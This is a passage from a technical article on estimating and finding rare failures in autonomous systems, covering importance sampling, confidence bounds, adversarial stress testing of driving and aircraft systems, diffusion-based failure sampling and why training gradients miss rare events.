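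The "safe" version starts with a heavy-tailed distribution, which often produces extreme values, and gradually shifts to a narrower one as it finds the failures. It also begins with twenty components and removes those it doesn't need. Its average error was 8 percent, with a spread of 15 percent. This is a clear improvement, but the problem has only two inputs, and the method still depends on a graded score.

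Seeing plenty of failures is therefore not enough. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as problems become harder, the estimate converges on the true value if and only if a certain ratio becomes negligible. The ratio is the weight of a failure, drawn as it would occur in normal operation, divided by np. In the glare example, half of all real failures have a weight of 100, and np is 300/10,000, or 0.03. The ratio for those failures is more than 3,000, and making it small would take many times a million trips.

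An earlier result puts the required sample size at about e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real failures and the proposal. For the glare example, this gives only about 1,400 trips, which would almost certainly include no glare. Beh and colleagues explain that the rule works when the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average, but here the weights for ice and glare differ by a factor of 500,000.

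They also found a possible drawback in proposals that fit the failures very closely. When failure means passing a single threshold, as in the wind example, sampling from the best-fitting bell curve keeps the number of samples needed from growing as failures become rarer. But in that example the curve is only about a fifth as wide as the original, so the rare gusts far above 4 have enormous weights and the variance of the estimate is infinite. The calculation above avoided this by keeping the original width. Beh and colleagues conjecture that once there are enough samples for both methods to work, plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than the narrow proposal.

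### Limiting the damage

A common safeguard is to draw some of the situations from the nominal distribution. If half come from there, every situation is at least half as common in the test as in normal operation, so no weight can exceed 2. In the glare example, this reduces the trips needed for a 10 percent error from 50 million to about 1 million, the same as plain Monte Carlo, but the 300-trip test would still have only a 1.5 percent chance of including glare.

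Limiting the weights also makes it possible to calculate an upper bound on p that holds with a stated confidence. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

N is the number of episodes, V is the observed variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and 1 − β is the confidence. The last term allows for failures that did not occur in the test. With 300 trips, a maximum weight of 2 and 95 percent confidence, the robot's bound is about 5.8 percent, which is correct but useless because p is 1 in 10,000. The last term alone takes about 170,000 trips to fall that low. So 300 trips are enough to estimate the risk from ice, but not to rule out an equal risk from another cause.

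Dietrich and colleagues tested the bound on failures that were not very rare. In a braking scenario where about 0.8 percent of starting conditions led to a collision, their bound approached the true rate much faster than the standard bound from plain Monte Carlo. In a quadcopter simulation, the gain was slight. After a million samples, their bound was 1.38 percent and the standard bound was 1.43 percent, while the true rate was about 1.37 percent. The region their method identified as dangerous did not contain all the failures.

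Another safeguard is to run plain Monte Carlo alongside importance sampling. Uesato and colleagues suggest splitting the episodes between the two and using the plain estimate whenever it is based on at least several failures. This at most doubles the number of episodes needed. For the humanoid, they also checked the answer against 20 million ordinary episodes, and the close agreement suggests that their failure predictor had not missed a major way of falling. A tester who uses importance sampling because plain Monte Carlo would take too many episodes usually can't make this check.

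### Long episodes

So far each episode has had one altered situation and one weight. In a driving simulation, the tester may alter what happens at every moment, so the episode's weight is the product of the weights at all those moments. As the number of moments grows, this product soon varies widely from one episode to the next.

In a simple case from *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), two cars start 15 metres apart at 70 kilometres per hour, and the simulation runs for 100 time steps. One sampler makes the rear car's sensor detect the obstacle only half the time, regardless of the circumstances. This causes many crashes, but those crashes may be very unlikely with the real sensor.

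Suppose the real sensor misses the obstacle 1 percent of the time, independently at each step, and the simulated sensor in the test misses it 50 percent of the time. Each miss in the test has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each detection has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. A run with 50 misses and 50 detections has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so its crash adds almost nothing to the estimate. Almost all of p comes from runs with far fewer misses, which this test almost never produces.

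The paper's own method learns a better proposal in ten stages of 100 simulations. A small neural network sets the chance of a miss according to the distance between the cars, so the test can concentrate misses at the distances where they matter.

### Changing one vehicle at critical moments

Importance sampling is harder in traffic because many vehicles make choices at every step. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, show that if the tester alters all of these choices, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of vehicles times the number of time steps. Because most crashes involve few vehicles and develop in a short time, their test alters only one vehicle at a time, and only at moments when its behaviour could cause a crash.

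They first built a simulation of ordinary highway traffic from driving records collected in Michigan. Every second, each surrounding vehicle chooses one of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking. It chooses each manoeuvre as often as human drivers did in similar positions.

The adversarial version also calculates, at every step, the criticality of each manoeuvre open to each nearby vehicle. This is how often human drivers make the manoeuvre in that position, multiplied by how likely it is to lead to a crash with the car under test. A sudden swerve that no human driver makes has a criticality of zero, and so does a common manoeuvre that poses no danger.

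The tester does not know how the car under test will react, so the program uses standard models of driver behaviour to estimate the chance of a crash. For one car following another, the program learned these chances by reinforcement learning in about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. These estimates provide a graded signal, which a yes-or-no crash record does not.

The program then adds up the criticality of each vehicle's manoeuvres. If every total is zero, all vehicles continue to behave naturally. Otherwise the vehicle with the highest total becomes the "principal other vehicle", and the program draws its next manoeuvre, u, from

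Q(u) = εP(u) + (1 − ε)V(u)/C.

P(u) is the natural frequency of the manoeuvre u, V(u) is its criticality, C is the vehicle's total criticality, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. With ε at 0.5, the vehicle behaves naturally half the time and chooses manoeuvres by criticality the other half.

Suppose the only dangerous manoeuvre is cutting in front of the car, and human drivers in that position do this 1 time in 1,000. The program raises the rate to about 1 in 2 and gives the manoeuvre a weight of about 0.002. Every other manoeuvre has a weight of 2. Because Q(u) is never less than εP(u), the weight at any single moment is at most 1/ε, and every natural manoeuvre remains possible. The estimate therefore stays unbiased even if the driver models are wrong, though bad models make it converge more slowly.

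The episode's weight is the product of only the weights at the critical moments, because everything else follows its natural distribution. For one of the two cars they tested, Feng and colleagues altered 6.5 of the roughly 380 manoeuvres that nearby vehicles made per mile. Each 400-metre test included, on average, about 95 manoeuvres, of which 1.6 were altered. If each alteration raised the average squared weight by 5 percent, altering all 95 would raise it about a hundredfold, but altering 1.6 would raise it by about 8 percent.

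One car crashed about once every 513,000 simulated miles, and the other about once every 1.54 million. The researchers ran each test until the 90 percent confidence interval was within 30 percent of the estimate.

| Car | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in adversarial traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crash per 513,000 miles | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| One crash per 1.54 million miles | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

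In adversarial traffic, the safer car crashed in about 1 test in 22. After weighting, its overall crash rate and its rates for five types of crash matched those in ordinary traffic, within the precision of the test. The researchers had also run the 141 million ordinary tests, so this match is strong evidence that the method did not miss a common type of crash. The size of the speed-up is less certain. The average number of adversarial tests the safer car needed ranged from 2,270 to 9,400 across different values of ε.

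The method makes crashes more frequent in simulation only if they begin with another vehicle's manoeuvre. If the car under test sometimes swerves off an empty road, that crash can still happen in the simulation, with a weight of 1, but it is as rare as in ordinary driving. The 2021 experiments covered only highways, in dry weather and daylight, and did not test the car's perception. Feng and colleagues suggest that testers could test perception by altering a few critical features of the images in the same way, if they could identify those features.

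### A third-party driving test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a safety test that uses the method and is designed for outside assessors, who have no access to a car's software. The test also includes a set of fixed exercises, similar to a human driving test, which check that the car can handle familiar situations such as another vehicle cutting in.

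The new version extends the traffic to city streets, with junctions and roundabouts, and changes how crashes begin. Recorded driving contains too few crashes to copy, so Liu and colleagues make simulated drivers occasionally and briefly overlook a nearby vehicle. They then adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles that in real accident records.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The match matters because an error in the simulated crash rate would carry over into every result. But it is weaker evidence than it appears, since the researchers had tuned the simulation to real crash data. Matching the crash rate of human drivers also does not prove that the simulation presents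 an automated car with the right dangers.

Autoware.Universe, an openly available driving system, passed 6 of the test's 14 fixed exercises and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles in the simulated city, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. It also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts during the test, a fault that its developers then fixed. Measuring such a high crash rate does not require importance sampling, because with a crash about every 330 miles, plain Monte Carlo would reach a 10 percent error in about 33,000 simulated miles.

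## Searching for failures with adversarial scenarios

Autoware's developers could fix the roundabout fault because the test produced a specific failure. They could not have learned what to repair from a crash rate alone. Engineers who want such examples often search for failures directly, using an adversary, which is a program that picks the situations or disturbances most likely to make the system fail.

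### Four different goals

In this section a situation, x, can also be a whole sequence of disturbances, such as every gust or sensor error in an episode, and c(x) is 1 if it makes the system fail. A tester may want to

- find any failure, meaning any x with c(x) = 1 (failure search, or falsification);
- find the most likely failure, the failing x with the highest P(x);
- sample the whole range of failures, drawing each failing x with probability P(x)/p;
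- estimate p itself.

Corso and colleagues define all of these except sampling, which is the goal of *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024).

Finding a failure implies nothing about p. Suppose a tester compares two planners for an automated truck on a motorway with a car in the next lane.

| What the car does | How often it happens | Planner A | Planner B |
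|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in 20 metres ahead | 1 in 1,000 encounters | avoids it | crashes |
| Cuts in 10 metres ahead | 1 in 1 million | avoids it | crashes |
| Swerves into the side of the truck | 1 in 100 million | crashes | crashes |

A search that tries the most violent manoeuvres first will find the swerve on its first attempt with either planner, so the results won't show that planner B crashes about 100,000 times as often as the other.

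The most likely failure is more informative. For planner B it is the 20-metre cut-in, which has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, so p is at least that high. But a planner that crashed in a thousand different manoeuvres, each with a frequency of 1 in a million, would have the same p and look a thousand times safer if judged by its most likely failure.

A sample of planner B's failures would consist almost entirely of 20-metre cut-ins, so its engineers would know what to fix first. They still would not know p, because if other drivers made all three manoeuvres ten times less often, p would be a tenth as large but the sample would look the same.

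Estimating p can also serve the other goals. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) concentrates on p because the test finds failures along the way, and the tester can then pick out the most likely one.

### A failure predictor trained on weaker agents

The failure predictor that Uesato and colleagues used for importance sampling in 2018 can also guide a search for scenarios in which the agent fails. It learns from the agent's failures during training, so the final agent does not have to fail often.

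For each training episode, the researchers recorded the starting situation, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions to explore, and whether the episode failed. They discarded the earliest episodes, in which the agent failed constantly, and trained a neural network on the rest. The network estimates f(x, θ), the chance that an agent described by θ fails when it starts in situation x. For the humanoid, the network compares a pose with the 32 most similar poses in the records and gives a higher estimate if none of them is close.

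To search for a failure, they drew 10,000 standing poses from the nominal distribution and ran the final agent only from the pose with the highest predicted chance of a fall. If the agent stayed up, they drew another 10,000. With a perfect predictor, it would be quicker to run the single worst pose repeatedly until the agent fell. Drawing new poses each time protects the search when the predictor is badly wrong about one of them.

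They did the same with simulated racing cars, where the starting situation is the shape of the track and a failure is any collision with a wall. For comparison, they also restarted the humanoid from every pose that had made it fall in training, beginning with the most recent. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure, taking the median across five agents.

| Task | Plain Monte Carlo | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
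|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Driving | 1,000 | not applicable | 5 |

The time saving is smaller because the predictor needs training. For the humanoid, plain testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, while the predictor took 70 minutes to train and 6 minutes to find one. The search also needed fewer episodes when it chose from more poses. The median was 173 episodes when it picked the worst of 1,000 poses, 33 with 10,000 poses, and 11 with 100,000.

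The predictor also helped to choose among the 50 saved versions of the humanoid. In plain testing, 36 of them never failed, and 500,000 episodes were not enough to identify the most reliable ones. Testing with the predictor quickly revealed the weak versions, and the version chosen with it was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain testing.

### When weak agents are a poor guide

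The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which the failure chance splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ).

Here g is how dangerous the situation is and h is how prone the agent is to failure. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, its records supply examples for learning g at 1,000 times the rate. The final agent's h is still hard to learn, but an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same amount. The ranking of situations and the proposal distribution stay the same, so the search and the estimate both still work.

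The assumption can fail when an agent learns a new skill. Suppose early versions of the delivery robot stop whenever something blocks the way, and crash mainly on sharp corners. The final version has mastered corners and learned to overtake parked vans. On 1 trip in 10,000, a cyclist is passing a van as the robot overtakes it, and the robot hits the cyclist half the time, so p is 1 in 20,000.

In the training records, parked vans are among the safest situations because the early versions stopped behind them. Each batch of 10,000 starting situations contains about one van with a cyclist, but also many sharp corners, which the predictor ranks higher. The search therefore always runs the robot on corners and never finds the crash. Plain Monte Carlo would find it after about 20,000 trips on average. Correcting h would not help, because g differs between the two versions.

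The humanoid had only one task throughout training, which may be why its early falls predicted later ones so well. But specific failures did not always persist. One of the five final agents handled every pose that had made it fall in training, although it still fell from others.

Testers face the same risk whenever they look for a system's failures by searching a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator or a related policy. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) find that such failures often do not transfer, and use a limited number of tests on the real target to correct the predictions. Their method compares the two systems' results on similar scenarios and gives the stand-in more influence where the results rise and fall together, and none where they are unrelated. In driving, robot-arm and walking-robot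 tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as competing methods with the same number of target tests.

The correction needs a graded measure of danger, such as the time left before a collision. If the tester records only crashes, and the first fifty tests on the target all end safely, the results contain no variation to compare with the stand-in's.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the search as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner is the adversary. At each moment the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as a gust, a sensor error or another driver's manoeuvre, and the system under test reacts as it normally would. The adversary's reward is

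- log P(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, where xₜ is the disturbance and sₜ is the current state of the simulation;
- a fixed bonus at the end if the system has failed;
- minus the miss distance at the end if it has not, where the miss distance measures how close the episode came to a failure.

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. If the bonus is large enough, every failure scores higher than every safe episode, and the most probable failure scores highest.

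For example, suppose the truck clips a car whenever the errors in its estimate of the car's position add up to 4 standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, an error of z standard deviations lowers the log-probability by z²/2 compared with no error. A single error of 4 therefore lowers it by 8, while four errors of 1 lower it by only 2 in total. Both sequences cause a crash, but the second is e⁶ (about 400) times as likely, so the adversary learns to produce small, steady errors instead of a sudden large one.

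Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. In each episode, the search first follows branches that score high on estimated reward plus a bonus for being rarely visited. Occasionally, it adds a new branch. When the episode reaches a point not yet in the tree, the search completes it with random disturbances, then uses the total reward to update the estimate for every branch along the path. It saves the best sequence of disturbances it has found.

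The adversary does not need to see inside the system. It only has to set the simulator's random seeds, the numbers that determine its random draws, and anyone can reproduce the failure exactly by using the same seeds again. This suited the original application, an aircraft collision-avoidance system called ACAS X, because the researchers received its prototypes as finished software with a hidden internal state. They searched encounters between two and three aircraft for near mid-air collisions and reported the results to the development team. (Corso and colleagues describe such an event as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.)

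A second version of the method runs simulators of a new and an old system side by side and rewards the adversary when only the new one fails. Lee and colleagues used it to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS. It could also help a company check whether a software update has introduced a fault.

An adversary rewarded for choosing likely disturbances may learn to choose ordinary ones and never reach a failure, because it earns that reward at every step but the bonus for causing a failure only at the end. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) studied this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, with a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian crossing the road. Other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve some versions of the task without the distance between the car and the pedestrian as a guide. Go-explore, which returns to promising states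 and explores onward from them, still found failures without this guide.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling

An adversary that often causes failures tends to cause the same one repeatedly. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as the main drawback of failure search, which usually finds a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Delecki and colleagues developed diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) to produce the full range of failures.

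A diffusion model learns to generate new data by gradually adding noise to examples and learning to reverse the process. In DiFS the examples are sequences of disturbances, and each has a score for how close the system came to failing. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw disturbances from the nominal distribution, simulate them and record their scores. Train the model to generate disturbances for any requested score.
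2. Set a threshold that separates the most dangerous half of the runs from the rest.
3. Request disturbances with scores between the threshold and outright failure. Simulate them and record the scores that they actually produce.
4. Move the threshold so that it separates the most dangerous half of the new runs. Add the new runs to the data and retrain the model on the dangerous ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

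The stages resemble those of the cross-entropy method, but the model can learn sets of failures of almost any shape and reuses earlier runs. Both methods need a graded score.

Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with AST and with a cross-entropy method whose proposal combined two bell curves. One test used a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings because of sensor errors. Another used an F-16's ground-avoidance system, which fails about once in 9,000 runs. Each method had 100,000 simulations, in which plain Monte Carlo would probably have produced no lander failures. A real failure counts as covered if at least one generated failure closely resembles it.

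| System | Method | Generated runs that fail | Real failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | AST | 91% | 3% |
| Lunar lander | DiFS | 67% | 88% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy | 0% | none |
| F-16 | AST | 41% | 0.2% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 69% | 98% |
| F-16 | Cross-entropy | 42% | 34% |

On the lander, AST was the best method for finding a failure but very poor at covering the different ways the lander can fail. Its low coverage is partly due to its design, since AST is designed to find one likely failure and Delecki and colleagues scored it on the whole range.

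Measuring coverage required a set of real failures, and collecting 1,000 for the lander took two billion ordinary simulations and 520 days of processor time. This check matters because the published algorithm includes no importance weights, so it doesn't guarantee that common failures will be common in the sample. A tester without enough processor time for the check has to assume that the coverage is adequate.

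Later results from driving simulations also favour diffusion models, though less uniformly. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), the diffusion model had a higher failure rate than the cross-entropy method in all scenarios but one. In that scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too many examples of a rare kind of failure and too few of two others. The diffusion model's highest collision rate was 21 percent of samples.

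### A test on a commercial truck

Until July 2026, researchers had tested AST and DiFS for driving almost entirely on simple driver models. That month, a team from Stanford and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics applied both methods to a commercial planner. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, a car cuts in front of a simulated truck on a highway while errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. In ordinary simulations with these errors, a standard driver model crashed 40 percent of the time, while the commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 runs.

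The team trained each adversary on 1,000 episodes and then evaluated it on 300 more.

| Method | Total running time | Evaluation episodes | Share that ended in a collision | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 26 hours | 2,000 | 0% | n/a |
| AST | 14 hours | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 17 hours | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The percentages measure how good each adversary was at causing collisions, not the truck's crash rate, which the experiment did not estimate. By the rule of three, 2,000 episodes without a collision show only that p is below 1.5 in 1,000 with this noise.

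AST was about thirty times as productive, but it mostly repeated one pattern and chose much less likely errors than DiFS. Taken literally, the difference in log-probability makes a typical AST collision less likely than a typical DiFS collision by a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹, although the comparison is rough because longer episodes add more terms to the total. AST even pushed the car's apparent position to the right and then to the left, when only the leftward error was needed to cause the collision.

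The repetition helped somewhat with diagnosis. When the team moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or farther away, the trained AST adversary caused a collision in all 200 episodes, so the weakness it had found did not depend on one exact distance. The team then grouped 300 AST failures into three typical error patterns using principal component analysis, which summarises many sequences by the few patterns that account for most of their variation. Replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario the team tried. Errors along the road mattered more than errors across it.

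The team set the noise as an upper limit rather than measuring it from real sensors. Its standard deviation along the road was 1 metre plus 2 percent of the distance to the car, and the team argued that a sensor within this limit should be at least as safe. But the model scores the error at each moment separately. If a slightly misaligned sensor made the car always appear half a metre too far left, the model would treat this as a long series of independent errors and give it a tiny probability. The likelihoods may therefore be very wrong for persistent faults. The researchers have not yet investigated whether the simulated collisions would happen on a real road.

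### Collisions that nobody could avoid

The team classified four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than its physical limit of 7 metres per second squared to stop in time. They attributed the other five to the planner.

An adversary that controls the other vehicles can nearly always cause a collision. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. Li and colleagues call the resulting error false rejection, meaning that the vehicle fails a test it could not have passed. They argue that most methods for generating critical tests are prone to this error because they ignore how quickly the vehicle can brake or accelerate.

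Deciding whether a collision was avoidable is hard because it depends on when the vehicle could have started to react. In the truck tests, the required braking exceeded the limit an average of only 0.23 seconds before impact. By then the truck could not stop, but a better planner might have braked a second earlier.

A simple rule can make the opposite mistake. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts a collision as avoidable if, at any instant, the car had 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than its stopping distance,

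v²/(2a) + 1.5 metres,

where v is its speed and a is maximum braking of 6.5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second this comes to about 32 metres. Read literally, the rule classes the oncoming car's last-second swerve as avoidable, because the road ahead was clear just before it. The paper itself treats the result as only weak evidence that the driving system was at fault.

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first plans another vehicle's attack against a car that does not react. The program then fixes the attack and looks for a safe response that begins only after the attack has become visible. The car therefore can't escape by reacting to something that has not happened yet, and the program can't make the scenario easy by moving the attacker out of the way.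 In one example, a vehicle cuts in and slows down, and the car avoids it by braking at 2.8 metres per second squared. From written descriptions, the program produced valid scenarios for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that its data could represent.

*RiskStage* (2026) uses a similar filter. It tries a range of speed changes and sideways movements, each starting after the other vehicle begins its manoeuvre, and keeps a conflict only if at least one avoids a collision.

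These filters discard some avoidable collisions along with the unavoidable ones. If the only way to avoid a collision is to brake and steer in a way that the program did not try, the filter removes the scenario. The filters are also unsuitable for estimating the failure probability p, because unavoidable collisions still injure people and count towards p, even though they are not faults for the engineers to fix.

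### Making the scenarios realistic

Some avoidable collisions never happen in real traffic. Testers have three main ways to keep an adversary realistic, but each causes them to miss some failures.

Likelihood penalties, like the log-probability reward in AST, lower the score of improbable behaviour. They work with any simulator, but somebody has to supply the probabilities, and errors in them change which failures score highest. For planner B, the search would return the 20-metre cut-in and might not reveal the 10-metre one until engineers had fixed the first. Corso and colleagues describe searches that use rules instead of probabilities, penalising other drivers for breaking traffic laws. This makes those drivers more believable but steers the search away from collisions that begin when somebody runs a red light.

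Learned traffic models copy the behaviour of recorded drivers. A generator called Strive compresses recorded traffic movements into a set of numbers, which a neural network can turn back into movements, and varies the numbers until a collision occurs. The vehicles should move naturally because the network has learned only from real traffic. But behaviour missing from the recordings, such as driving the wrong way up a slip road, will probably be missing from the scenarios too. Ordinary recordings also contain very few crashes. The widely used nuScenes collection, for example, has only about five and a half hours of driving, in 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each.

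In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the seconds before impact in generated crashes and in reconstructions of real ones. In the real crashes, drivers typically noticed the danger and braked increasingly hard. The attacking vehicles generated by Strive and by LD-scene, a more recent diffusion-based method, mostly kept accelerating.

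Peng and colleagues' own system, CrashSim, released in October 2026, uses real crashes as a guide. An AI model that can interpret images examines an overhead view of ordinary traffic and picks a vehicle that could plausibly cause a crash, taking into account how common each type of crash is. CrashSim then searches a small library of reconstructed crashes and near-crashes for a similar case. It copies the other vehicle's changes of distance and direction over six seconds of that case, applies them from the chosen vehicle's current position, and uses the resulting path to steer a diffusion model trained on ordinary traffic. It also tries to match when the driver in the real case noticed the danger and began to brake.

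The emergency response took up 32 percent of the sequence in real crashes, 22 percent in CrashSim's crashes, and 12 percent when the researchers removed the library. The mix of crash types was also close to the real one. About 9 percent of the generated crashes would have to change category to match it, compared with 28 percent without the image model. Lane-change crashes were still too common because nuScenes contains many vehicles driving side by side.

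The researchers used CrashSim to build nuCrash, a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes, and ran five planners on it. nuCrash separated the planners more clearly than ordinary nuScenes traffic did, widening the gap between the best and worst scores from 0.08 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the collisions may have been unavoidable, because CrashSim rewards realistic movement and dangerous encounters but does not check whether the planner could have escaped. The scenarios are also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues list more reactive traffic as future work.

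A library of past crashes cannot guide the search for failures unlike those it contains. If CrashSim finds no sufficiently similar case, it generates the scene without a real crash to guide it. The library also records the mistakes of human drivers, and few of those crashes would give testers a reason to check whether an automated car drives past stopped school buses.

Researchers often narrow the coverage further when they turn crash records into tests. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) tells its language model not to write rear-end or head-on collisions, and gives an oncoming driver turning left across the car's path as an example of what to avoid. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) keeps only rear-end collisions, the most common type among 143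 crashes in China.

Zhou's search, run on the Baidu Apollo driving system, found about 97 percent of the crashes among 60,480 possible scenarios. All of those scenarios take place on a straight, dry road in clear daylight, because Zhou chose the most common value for each condition. The tests include no ice because only 2 of the 143 crashes used to choose the conditions happened on a frozen road. After Zhou removed outliers, the average braking of the car in front was no higher than 1.85 metres per second squared, far below an emergency stop.

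## Why training gradients miss rare events

Finding a system's failures makes it safer only once engineers train it to avoid them. Most methods for training neural networks follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters improves its results fastest. The learner estimates this direction from a batch of episodes. When failures are rare, most batches contain none, so the estimate can point the wrong way.

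### The policy gradient on an icy route

A policy gradient makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. For a batch of n trips, the estimate is

g = (1/n) × Σ (Rᵢ − b) ∇log π(aᵢ).

Rᵢ is the return of trip i, aᵢ is the action the robot chose, and π(aᵢ) is the probability its policy gave that action. ∇log π(aᵢ) is the change in the parameters that makes the action more likely. The baseline b is a typical return, which the learner subtracts from Rᵢ to reduce noise.

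Suppose the delivery robot cannot see ice, and a single parameter sets its probability of driving fast, currently 1/2. With the usual logistic formula, ∇log π is +1/2 after a fast trip and −1/2 after a slow one. A crash subtracts 100,000 from the reward, so the average reward is 9 for driving slowly and 5 for driving fast. The table shows what the robot learns from a batch of 400 fast trips and 400 slow ones. A positive gradient estimate makes driving fast more likely.

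| Crashes in the batch | Chance | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | +0.25 |
| 1 | 2% | −62.25 |
| 2 or more | 0.02% | −124.75 or lower |

The estimate is unbiased, because its average over all batches is −1, the true gradient. But 98 updates in 100 push toward higher speed, and the occasional update after a crash is about 250 times as large and points the other way. The estimate's standard deviation is about 9, and a batch would need about 62,500 trips to reduce it to 1, the size of the gradient.

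Many training programs limit the size of each update so that one unusual batch cannot ruin the policy. In this example, a limit of 1 would shrink the −62.25 update to −1, and the average update would become about +0.22. The robot would then learn to drive fast however many trips it made, because the limit has in effect changed the objective by reducing the penalty for a crash.

### The curse of rarity as a theorem

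Liu and Feng prove a general result about this kind of noise. They divide the training data into critical and ordinary events, and let Y be one component of a single sample's gradient. They then compare two estimates, one that averages Y over all n samples and one that sets Y to zero for every ordinary sample but still divides by n.

They make two assumptions:

- **Zero average:** the ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, although individual samples may.
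- **Equal size:** the square of Y is independent of whether the sample is critical, so critical samples account for a share P(B) of its total, where P(B) is the probability of a critical event.

The zero-average assumption gives both estimates the same mean, μ. With the equal-size assumption, the variance per sample of the critical-only estimate is

E[Y²]P(B) − μ² ≤ P(B) × (E[Y²] − μ²).

The bracket on the right is the variance per sample when the learner uses all the data. Doing so therefore makes the variance at least 1/P(B) times as large.

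The variance ratio grows in proportion to 1/P(B). Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential in rarity, which they define as −log₁₀ P(B). When an event's probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, its rarity rises from 3 to 6 and the variance ratio rises from 1,000 to a million.

Under the same assumptions, if critical events have a probability of 1 in 1,000, an estimate with a 10 percent error needs at least 100 million samples when the learner uses all of them, and at least 100,000 when it ignores the ordinary ones. Those 100,000 samples include about 100 critical events, the same number of failures that plain Monte Carlo needs for a 10 percent error. Ignoring ordinary samples removes the noise they add, but the learner still has to collect the critical events.

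Ordinary samples can average zero because each one is zero, or because large positive and negative values cancel. If each is zero, discarding the ordinary samples doesn't change the estimate. The equal-size assumption rules this case out, and all of the benefit in the theorem comes from removing values that would otherwise cancel.

Liu and Feng argue that the equal-size assumption is roughly true early in training, when a network's parameters are still random. The assumption is badly wrong for the icy route, where a crash contributes about −50,000 before averaging and an ordinary trip contributes 0.25 if the baseline is 9.5. Nearly all the noise comes from the crashes, so discarding every trip without ice would reduce the variance by only about 1 part in 100,000.

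### Why the theorem suits adversaries better than drivers

The zero-average assumption also fails for the delivery robot. Trips without ice contribute +0.25 to the true gradient, because driving fast earns more reward on them, and icy trips contribute −1.25. The total is −1, so using only the icy trips would still push the robot in the right direction. But if the penalty for a crash is 10,000, the icy trips contribute −0.125 and the true gradient is +0.125. Discarding the trips without ice would then make the robot slow down when driving faster would increase its expected reward.

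The rewards for making progress and driving smoothly appear in ordinary driving data, so a driver that learned only from dangerous moments might learn to stop whenever it could.

An adversary trained to cause crashes is rewarded only when a crash happens. Suppose a vehicle far behind the car under test changes lanes, and half a minute later an unrelated vehicle hits the car. The policy gradient makes the lane change more likely, even though it had nothing to do with the crash. In other episodes, the distant vehicle stays in its lane before an unrelated crash, and the gradient makes staying in lane more likely.

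These errors cancel exactly on average. If every action a in a state leads to the same expected return v, the average contribution is

Σ π(a) × v∇log π(a) = v∇Σ π(a) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Liu and Feng use the training of adversarial vehicles as their example of data that meet the assumption. They add that it need not hold exactly, provided that ordinary samples contribute far less than critical ones.

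### Dense reinforcement learning

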